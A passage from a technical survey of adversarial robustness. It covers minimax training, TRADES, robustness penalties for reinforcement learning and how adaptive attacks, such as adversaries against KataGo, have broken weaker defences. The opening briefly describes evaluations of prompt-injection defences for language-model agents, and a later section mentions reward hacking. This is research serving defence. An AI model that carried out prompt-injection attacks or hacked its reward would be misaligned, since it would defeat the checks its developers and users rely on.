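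Another option is to stop relying on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result won't carry over to jailbreaks, because judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder than looking for a known secret.

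For agents, the equivalent is to control which actions the program allows. One such system, CaMeL, plans its tool calls before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out this type of defence because their attacks could not have worked in most of their scenarios, though they add that it suits only some tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), designers had so far tested defences that act outside the model mainly on fixed benchmarks, the same kind of test that had made earlier defences look secure.

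## Deriving a regulariser from a maximin objective

Most of the designers described so far built a defence first and then looked for attacks on it. A maximin method searches for attacks during training, so each update responds to the attack that most degrades the model at that point. The same idea can produce a robust regulariser, a penalty that developers add to an ordinary training loss.

### The saddle-point objective

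Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make its average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every input first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. The inner maximisation searches the perturbation set $B(x)$ for the input with the highest loss, as a white-box attacker would. The outer minimisation finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on these worst-case inputs. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939.

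They call this a saddle-point problem, which is slightly imprecise. At a true saddle point, neither side would gain by moving second, and Hamm and Mehra stress that the best worst-case defence need not be a saddle point.

A cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.693, means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half and therefore predicts it. If the worst-case loss on an input is below this threshold, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The three-weight classifier's worst-case loss is 0.533 when the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.1, and 0.744 when the limit is 0.2. This agrees with the earlier finding that the classifier is robust at 0.1 but not at 0.2.

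Minimax training approximates the objective with a loop:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) on each one against the current parameters, from a random starting point in the perturbation set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered inputs, treating those inputs as fixed.
4. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, discard the altered inputs and go on to the next batch.

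For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a perturbation limit of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each update therefore needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. They saw no point in restarting the attack within a batch, because each example reappears later with a new random start.

### Danskin's theorem

Under certain conditions, the gradient at the old worst input shows which way the worst-case loss will move when the parameters change, even though the worst input changes too. This follows from a theorem John Danskin published in 1967. Under those conditions, step 3 doesn't need to account for the change in the worst input.

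Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one example and $X^*(\theta)$ the set of inputs that attain it. The theorem requires the perturbation set to be non-empty and compact, which for images just means closed and bounded. The loss must also be differentiable in $\theta$ at every allowed input, with a gradient that varies continuously. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the parameters move in a direction $h$ is

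$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x' \in X^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y).$$

If there is only one worst input $x^*$, this simplifies to $\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y)$, which is what step 3 computes. The worst input changes with the parameters, but because it already maximises the loss, a small change to it has no first-order effect on the loss.

The three-weight classifier can serve as a check. With shifts of up to 0.1, the worst version of the input (0.3, 0.1, 0) is (0.2, 0.2, −0.1). The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about (−0.083, −0.083, 0.041) there. Subtracting this gradient changes the weights from (3, −1, 0.5) to (3.083, −0.917, 0.459). When the attack is recomputed for the new weights, the worst-case loss falls from 0.533 to 0.518. The step also moves the second and third weights closer to zero, although the loss includes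 no explicit penalty on their size.

When several inputs tie for the highest loss, stepping against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which this happens whatever the learning rate, contradicting a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues that such a step at any of the tied inputs lowers the worst-case loss.

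For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two attacks on it tie for worst, one with gradient (1, 2) and the other with gradient (1, −2). A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient (1, 2) lowers the loss from that attack by $5\eta$ but raises the loss from the other, and therefore the worst-case loss, by $3\eta$. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses. The theorem still holds because it takes the maximum over all the worst inputs, while the corollary uses only one.

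Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but near-ties cause the same problem when the step is large enough. Near-ties may well be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima around each image that were far apart but had very similar losses. They also report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, so the problem didn't stop the method from working.

Two other conditions fail. Common network components have kinks where the loss isn't differentiable, though training will almost never land exactly on one. More seriously, PGD may not find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the training step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is correct, but the guarantee then covers only that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation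 Models* (2019) accordingly describes the training method as a heuristic that has worked well in practice.

A weak search can also mislead training. Any input the search finds has a loss no higher than the true maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the objective looks best where this bound is loosest, which could draw the optimiser there. Training can therefore lower its loss by making the model robust or by making the attack fail, as in the earlier case of thermometer encoding with minimax training.

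### The penalty inside the objective

The worst-case loss on any example splits into two parts:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y) = L(\theta, x, y) + \Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y) - L(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the most harm an allowed attack can do. It is never negative, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. Minimax training therefore already contains a robust regulariser, although computing it usually requires a search.

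For a linear classifier no search is necessary. To lower the score $w^\top x$ as far as possible with shifts of up to $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\lVert w \rVert_1$. For the weights (3, −1, 0.5) this sum is 4.5, so shifts of up to 0.1 lower the score by 0.45, from 0.8 to 0.35. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, rises from 0.371 to 0.533. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the general formula is

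$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ln\big(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top (x+\delta)}\big) = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top x + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\big),$$

where $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest shift of any feature. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) takes this as its starting point for studying how such training behaves. A developer can minimise the right-hand side directly and never generate an attack.

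The penalty changes which classifier training selects. The weights (8/3, 0, 0) also give the input a score of 0.8, so both classifiers have the same ordinary training loss on this example. But the absolute values of these weights add up to only 2.67, so at a limit of 0.1 the worst-case loss is 0.462 instead of 0.533. An attacker would need to shift each feature by 0.3 to change the answer, compared with about 0.178 for the original weights.

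This looks like $L^1$ weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial formula puts the penalty inside the loss, so it shrinks once the model is confidently right. If the same classifier gives some input a score of 8, an attack with shifts of 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.0002, while weight decay adds the same penalty whatever the score. In a deep network, they found that weight decay coefficients small enough to let training succeed brought no benefit.

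### Other limits and the dual norm

The sum of absolute weights appears because the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately. A limit on some other norm $\lVert \delta \rVert$, meaning another way of measuring the size of a change, gives a different penalty. The largest drop in score is then $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$, where

$$\lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert u \rVert \le 1} w^\top u$$

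is called the dual norm. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) lists the common pairs, which give these results for the three-weight classifier:

| The attacker's limit applies to | The penalty uses | Value for (3, −1, 0.5) | Worst score at a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest change to any feature | The sum of absolute weights | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| The Euclidean length of the change | The Euclidean length of the weights | 3.20 | 0.48 |
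| The total change over all features | The largest absolute weight | 3 | 0.50 |

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to derive the same rule for all $\ell_p$ norms. The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. So even in this simplest case, the right regulariser depends on the threat model, and penalising the wrong norm trains the classifier against a different attacker.

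Deep networks have no such formula. For very small changes, a network's loss is nearly linear in the input, which suggests penalising the gradient with the dual norm:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) supports this connection theoretically by showing that adversarial training favours smooth classifiers with small gradients. Hamm and Mehra assume that the attacker takes one gradient step, and they differentiate through that step. This adds a similar penalty, proportional to the squared length of the gradient at the attacked input.

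But a small gradient is only weak evidence that the worst-case loss is small, as defensive distillation showed. When the earlier classifier's weights are multiplied by 100, the gradient formula gives about $10^{-33}$ for the harm from shifts of up to 0.2, but the true worst-case loss is 10. A penalty derived from a worst-case objective therefore gives no protection if the approximation is bad enough.

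### TRADES

A better-known regulariser for deep networks comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They begin by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the worst allowed attack:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs it gets right but which lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

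Lowering one of these two errors can raise the other. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate in stripes as wide as the attacker's limit. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example is a little unfair, because an input that moves to the next stripe does belong to the other class, but it shows why a developer might want to control the two terms separately.

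Both errors are counts of mistakes, which jump from 0 to 1 and so are hard to minimise. The paper replaces them with a smooth loss $\phi$. For two classes, let the model's answer be the sign of a score $f(x)$. An attack crosses the boundary when $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, or one is zero, so that their product is zero or negative. If $\phi$ is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative, then $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least as large as the count it replaces, for any positive $\lambda$. This leads to the objective

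$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(f(x)\,y) + \max_{x' \in B(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

which they call TRADES. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the regulariser. A theorem in the paper bounds the robust error, measured above the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve, using both terms. A companion theorem shows that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution.

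The table shows the regulariser for the three-weight classifier on its usual input, with $\phi(z) = \log_2(1+e^{-z})$:

| | Shifts up to 0.1 | Shifts up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Boundary error on this input | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 1.69 |

The penalty exceeds the error it bounds in every case, but with $\lambda = 1$ it hardly differs between safe and unsafe inputs. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the difference clear and puts more weight on robustness.

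The correct label $y$ doesn't appear in the regulariser. The attacker inside TRADES tries to make the model disagree with its own answer on the clean input, whereas the attacker inside minimax training tries to raise the loss on the true label. With many classes, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), TRADES measures this disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's two sets of probabilities,

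$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when they are identical. A few PGD steps search for the input that maximises it. The bound assumes the true maximum, so in practice TRADES shares the main weakness of minimax training.

### A regulariser for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it receives an observation of the state of its surroundings, and its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who alters the observation but not the surroundings. For example, a car may steer into a wall because its satellite positioning is slightly off.

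If the true state is $s$, the attacker can show the agent any $\hat{s}$ in a perturbation set $B(s)$. The agent then acts as if it were in $\hat{s}$, but the consequences depend on $s$. For a fixed policy, Huan Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating an estimate of each state's value converges to the value under the worst attack. Finding the best policy is harder. They prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state, and that a policy that randomises its actions can do better than any deterministic one. In their three-state example, the policy that is ideal without an attacker earns no reward when the attacker misreports the states, while acting at random still earns some.

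They therefore bound the damage. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the same quantity under the worst attack. Their bound is

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max|R|.$$

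Here $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to the same set of actions under the true and false observations, and $\max|R|$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step. If a false observation barely changes what the agent does, it can't reduce the reward much.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) reports that the constant $\alpha$ is wrong and should be $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. A small example confirms that the original constant is too low. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, then $-1$ on that step and every later one. It never takes the fatal action when it sees the true state, but a false observation makes it do so 1% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the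 worst attack lowers its expected discounted return by 0.0792, which exceeds the original bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

The correction raises the constant by at most a third, and by only 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$, so it doesn't undermine the case for the penalty. The bound is very loose with or without the correction. Total reward can't vary by more than $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$, so the corrected bound is uninformative unless the total variation distance is below $1-\gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, this means the action probabilities must shift by less than one percentage point. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason for choosing this penalty than as an estimate of the damage.

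To turn the bound into a penalty, Huan Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. Many policies for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, choose an action by adding random noise to an average action $\mu(s)$. If the noise has the same covariance $\Sigma$ in every state, the KL divergence has a simple form, and the penalty is

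$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big).$$

The sum runs over states that the agent visits in training, but the original bound requires the worst state anywhere. Andam and colleagues resolve this mismatch by proving their corrected bound for an average over visited states. They also derive bounds that include both this penalty and those from two rival methods, which helps to explain why combining the penalties had worked. Their method raises the penalty's weight during training when the agent is not yet robust enough, so the developer doesn't have to fix the weight in advance.

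For an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty instead grows when some allowed observation brings another action's estimated value close to that of the preferred action, much like a margin penalty in classification.

### Searching from below and bounding from above

Computing the penalty still means solving the inner maximisation. Ordinary gradient steps make no progress from $\hat{s} = s$, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and so its gradient is also zero. Huan Zhang and colleagues give two ways round this.

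Langevin search is one way to estimate the maximum penalty. It adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off its starting point so that the gradient can then guide it. The search ends at an allowed observation, where the penalty can't exceed the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound.

The other is convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with a simpler convex region containing all of the unit's possible input-output pairs. The calculation covers every allowed observation at once, along with some combinations of unit values that no observation could produce, so the result is an upper bound. It takes only a constant factor longer than evaluating the penalty once.

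Suppose the policy's average action is $\mu(s) = \max(s, 0) + \max(-s, 0)$, which is the absolute value of $s$. The true state is 0 and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.1 either way, so the largest possible change in the action is 0.1. A search that stopped early, at $\hat{s} = 0.08$, would give 0.08. The crudest relaxation bounds each of the two terms separately between 0 and 0.1 and gives 0.2, although the terms can't both reach 0.1 at once. A finer relaxation would give exactly 0.1 here, though usually some gap remains between the bound and the true maximum.

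A low penalty from a search may mean that the policy is stable or that the search failed, while a low upper bound proves that the policy is stable on those states. Minimising the upper bound guarantees only that the true penalty is no higher than the bound. Huan Zhang and colleagues write that the original objective "is guaranteed to be minimized" as well, which is too strong, because some other policy might have a lower true penalty and a looser bound.

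### KL penalties and altered rewards

Another common KL penalty protects against something else. Developers often train a policy $\pi$ to earn a reward $r$ while penalising its distance from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the model before this stage of training. This turns out to be a worst-case objective over rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \min_{\Delta} \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \quad \text{over all } \Delta \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

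An imaginary opponent subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward for each action, and the condition stops it from making large cuts to actions that the reference policy often takes. The equality follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the KL divergence. The opponent's best choice is $\Delta = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, which subtracts the most from actions whose probability the new policy raises by the largest factor relative to the reference policy.

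For example, let two actions have rewards 1 and 0, and let the reference policy choose evenly between them. A new policy that picks the better action 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average. With $\beta = 1$ the KL penalty is 0.368, which leaves 0.532. The opponent would change the rewards to 0.412 and 1.609, under which the policy also averages 0.532.

Related work chooses the set of rewards more deliberately. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) looks for a policy that does well under an unfavourable reward model, while penalising reward models that fit the human preference data badly. Its full title calls the resulting training term an "adversarial regularizer". It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy found by solving the minimax version of the problem also solves the maximin version, so developers can use whichever is easier. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating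 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst of all reward functions with a given correlation to the one developers can measure.

In all of these, the adversary represents the developers' uncertainty about the right reward. None of them limits what happens when someone alters the model's input, so a developer can't cite a KL penalty towards a reference policy as a defence against jailbreaks or doctored observations.

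### The argument that adaptive attackers gain nothing

Nobody seems to have set out the case for "maximin regularisers" under that name. The following version is a reconstruction, mostly from Mądry and colleagues and Hamm and Mehra:

1. During training, the model already faces the attacker's best reply, recomputed every time the model changes.
2. If the worst-case loss ends up low, the protection covers every attack in the perturbation set, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.
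3. The defence keeps no secrets, because the inner maximisation already assumes an attacker who can see all the parameters.
4. So an attacker who studies the finished defence gains no advantage over the attack used in training.

Premise 2 is almost a quotation. Mądry and colleagues write that a small adversarial loss gives a guarantee that "no allowed attack will fool the network". *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* similarly argues that the arms race will end only with defences that work against all attacks in a class. Premise 3 follows Hamm and Mehra, who focus on white-box attacks because the defender can't then rely on hiding the parameters. Premise 1 describes the saddle-point objective. Only the conclusion is reconstructed, and it follows easily because an adaptive attacker wants to maximise the loss over $B(x)$, and training has been reducing that maximum.

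The argument is valid, so any doubts must be about its premises. Premise 3 is the safest, since nothing in these methods needs to stay secret. Premise 1 is exactly true for a linear classifier, where the formula gives the best reply. For a deep network, it is true only to the extent that the search succeeds. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks using only gradients won't do much better than PGD, but they accept that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist.

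Even a perfect search might miss the model's mistakes, because the training attack maximises cross-entropy as a substitute for finding them. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) treats this substitution as a basic flaw in the usual method and proposes giving the attacker and the defender different objectives. The substitution does no harm on inputs where the worst cross-entropy is below $\ln 2$. On other inputs, the attack may select an altered image that the model classifies correctly, even though the model would misclassify another allowed image.

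The loop may also fail to reach a good solution that exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model training as a game in which each side repeatedly plays its best reply to the other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and even though the game has a unique, robust equilibrium. Minimax training takes small steps instead of full best replies, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows that training against the best reply at every step isn't always enough to reach a robust solution.

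Premise 2 applies only if the worst-case loss is low, and minimising that loss doesn't guarantee that it will be. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks sometimes predicted the same class for every input. Training also minimises the loss only on training examples, while attackers will use new inputs. And the premise covers only the perturbation set that the developers chose. Hamm and Mehra found that a defence optimised against gradient-based attacks was less robust to attacks generated by a neural network.

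Convex relaxation avoids the doubts about premise 1, because an upper bound holds whether or not anyone can find the best reply. Methods that rely on search, including standard minimax training and TRADES, need evidence that the search was good enough. Evaluators can test the argument on these methods. If it is right, a new attack designed with full knowledge of the model and kept within the same perturbation set should lower the model's accuracy only slightly more than a strong version of the training attack does.

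## Checking whether maximin regularisers resist adaptive attacks

If the argument for maximin regularisers is right, years of new attacks should have taken little off the published accuracy of minimax-trained models. For image classifiers, that is roughly what happened. Athalye and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with 47% accuracy when pixels could change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. AutoAttack brought it down to 44% in 2020. Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on three models whose developers had trained them with a robustness penalty, and the drops were just as small:

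| CIFAR-10 model | Earlier published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax training (2017) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Curvature penalty (2019) | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity penalty (2019) | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The curvature penalty, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, stops the gradient from changing quickly around each image. The local linearity penalty, from Qin and colleagues, searches the perturbation set for the point where the loss departs furthest from linear, and penalises that departure. Both are meant to make the gradient a reliable way to find the worst-case perturbation. A penalty that only hid the gradient would probably have failed against Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only the model's output scores.

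Training has also improved, and by 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same pixel limit. Researchers have good reason to attack such models, since a large drop in that figure would be a notable result. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve defences for language models, accept that image models gain meaningful robustness when developers optimise attacks against them during training, though only against the kinds of attack used there.

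The published figures are credible but not high. The 2017 model classifies 87% of untouched images correctly, but an attacker can still fool it on about half of those.

### When the search during training is too weak

Adversarial logit pairing has a training objective much like that of TRADES. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who proposed it in 2018, made an attacked copy of each training image and penalised the difference between the logits for the two versions. On ImageNet they reported 27.9% accuracy against an attacker who aims for a chosen wrong label, with pixel changes of up to 16. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye cut this to 0.6% under the same threat model, mainly by running PGD for many more steps, which found attacks that a shorter search missed and the penalty had not removed.

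Hamm and Mehra give a clearer example because they tested one classifier with two kinds of search. They trained a digit classifier with their one-step search and gradient penalty, then took the highest error over several one-step gradient attacks, including one computed against the finished model. The penalty usually lowered this error. At a pixel limit of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, the error was 2.5% with the penalty and 4.4% without it. At 0.4 it was 22.1% with the penalty and 35.5% without, but at 0.3 the model without the penalty did slightly better.

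They then built a different attacker, a small neural network that takes an image and its correct label and outputs an altered image. They trained this network against the finished classifier and held it to the same pixel limits.

| Pixel limit | Error under the worst gradient attack | Error under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 100% |
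| 0.4 | 22.1% | 100% |

The learned attack stayed within the perturbation set, so the defence's threat model covered it. The training search took only one gradient step, which is a very weak search, and it missed most of the fooling inputs. PGD with many steps would probably have exposed the same weakness.

Hamm and Mehra also trained a classifier against the attack network instead. Its error under a freshly trained attack network was at most 1.8% for limits up to 0.3, but rose to 36.4% at 0.4. Gradient attacks, which were not used in training, caused errors of 5.8% to 11.6%. This apparent improvement didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where gradient attacks remained very effective against classifiers trained this way. Hamm and Mehra suggest training against the strongest of several kinds of attack at every step, but left this for later work because of the computation required.

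### Nine rounds of attack and defence at Go

The board game Go is a useful test because an attacker can only play legal moves, so the rules define the full set of possible attacks. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but in 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary is weak enough for amateurs to defeat. It beats KataGo by luring it into misjudging a ring-shaped group of stones.

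Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to train this weakness away. In each of nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games once it could search a little before each move. It did much worse against new ones:

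| Opponent of the final program | Positions searched per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions, so the 81% is a serious failure. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Its trainers could query the program's network but had no access to its weights or to the intermediate versions. Searching more positions nearly stopped this adversary but not the last one in the series.

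KataGo's developer had also been adding positions from known attacks to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. By May 2024 the developer had added positions from two newer attacks, but Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that won 56% of games against the updated program, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring trick, with differences that people find minor. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

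This is only a partial test of minimax training. The adversary stayed fixed within each round, so the program faced nine opponents in total rather than a new best reply at every step. It also played only 18% of its training games against the adversary. Training the adversaries took eighteen times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues name this as the bottleneck, and a developer without enough computing to find the best reply can't claim to have trained against it.

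### Low loss on training data

Even a strong search covers only the training examples. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that minimax-trained image models suffer badly from what they called robust overfitting. Partway through training, usually soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, accuracy under attack starts to fall on new images, even though the training loss and accuracy under attack on the training images keep improving.

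They found this on several datasets, both when the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel and when it was limited in the Euclidean length of the whole change. A simple remedy, stopping training when accuracy under attack peaked on held-out images, recovered the lost accuracy. It also matched the gains of almost every improvement on minimax training published by then, including TRADES.

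Given that result, a new regulariser may look better than minimax training because the minimax-trained model it was compared with ran too long. A fair comparison uses a minimax-trained model of the same size, stopped at its best point.

### Attacks from outside the set

A perfectly solved objective still says nothing about changes outside the perturbation set. The three-weight classifier is robust on its usual input when each feature can shift by up to 0.1. Now give the attacker a limit of 0.3 on the Euclidean length of the whole change instead. The weights have a Euclidean length of 3.20, so the worst score is

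$$0.8 - 0.3 \times 3.20 = -0.16,$$

and the answer flips. The attacker moves the features to about (0.02, 0.19, −0.05). Most of the change goes into the first feature, which shifts by 0.28, nearly three times what the old limit allowed.

Images leave much more room for this. A limit of 8/255 on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image permits a total change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 permits a much smaller total change, but an attacker can apply all of it to one value, moving that value about sixteen times as far as the first limit allows. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

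Developers can train a model against several sets of perturbations at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may choose whether to limit the perturbation's largest change, its Euclidean length or its total change. The best earlier method had reached 40.6%. The combined set is larger but still excludes some perturbations, so developers who claim robustness should state the set's limits.

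### Penalties that stand in for the real harm

The penalty that Huan Zhang and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning limits how much a false observation can change an agent's actions, but the attacker wants to lower the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots that learn to hop or walk, using five attacks, two of which they designed themselves. The table gives average rewards. "Search" means they estimated the penalty by Langevin search, and "relaxation" means they bounded it from above.

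| Task | Training | No attack | Largest change of action | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Hopper | Penalty, search | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Hopper | Penalty, relaxation | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d | Penalty, search | 4,912 | 4,756 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d | Penalty, relaxation | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,076 |
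| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 1,140 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Penalty, search | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid | Penalty, relaxation | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,690 |

The penalty improved performance under attack on every task, with a very large gain on Humanoid, and reduced ordinary performance little or not at all. Across at least fifteen training runs per task, most agents trained with the penalty did better under attack than those trained without it, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

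The results for the Hopper agent trained with relaxation are worrying. The attack in the fourth column looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action most, which is the change the penalty limits. The agent kept 3,443 of its 3,704 reward under this attack. A second attack, called Robust Sarsa, first learns how much reward each action leads to under the agent's policy, then looks for a false observation that triggers a low-reward action. Robust Sarsa and a combination of the two attacks each removed about two-thirds of the reward. Small changes of action were enough to do this when the attacker chose ones that greatly reduced reward. Testing the agent only with the quantity used in training would have missed nearly all of the damage.

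In this table, relaxation did worse than search on all three tasks, although it might have been expected to give more robust agents because an upper bound can't miss an attack. With another learning algorithm, search did better on three of five tasks and relaxation on two. The rewards also vary a lot between episodes, so neither method is clearly better.

Huan Zhang and colleagues also tried plain adversarial training, which feeds the agent false observations while it learns. It did worse than no defence. On Hopper, the reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when they attacked half of the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked all of them. However, this baseline is a rather unfair test of minimax training, because the training attack looked for observations of states with a low estimated value. They point out that this is the wrong target, since the harm comes from what the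 agent does in its true state.

The penalty also worked on Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. At Pong, the attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. Lengthening the attack from 10 steps to 50 didn't reduce the rewards of the most robust agents any further.

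### A much larger test of the same penalty

All of those attacks came from the defence's own designers. Andam and colleagues have since tested the penalty independently, with far more effort. They have an interest in the outcome because they propose rival methods, but some of those methods also use the penalty.

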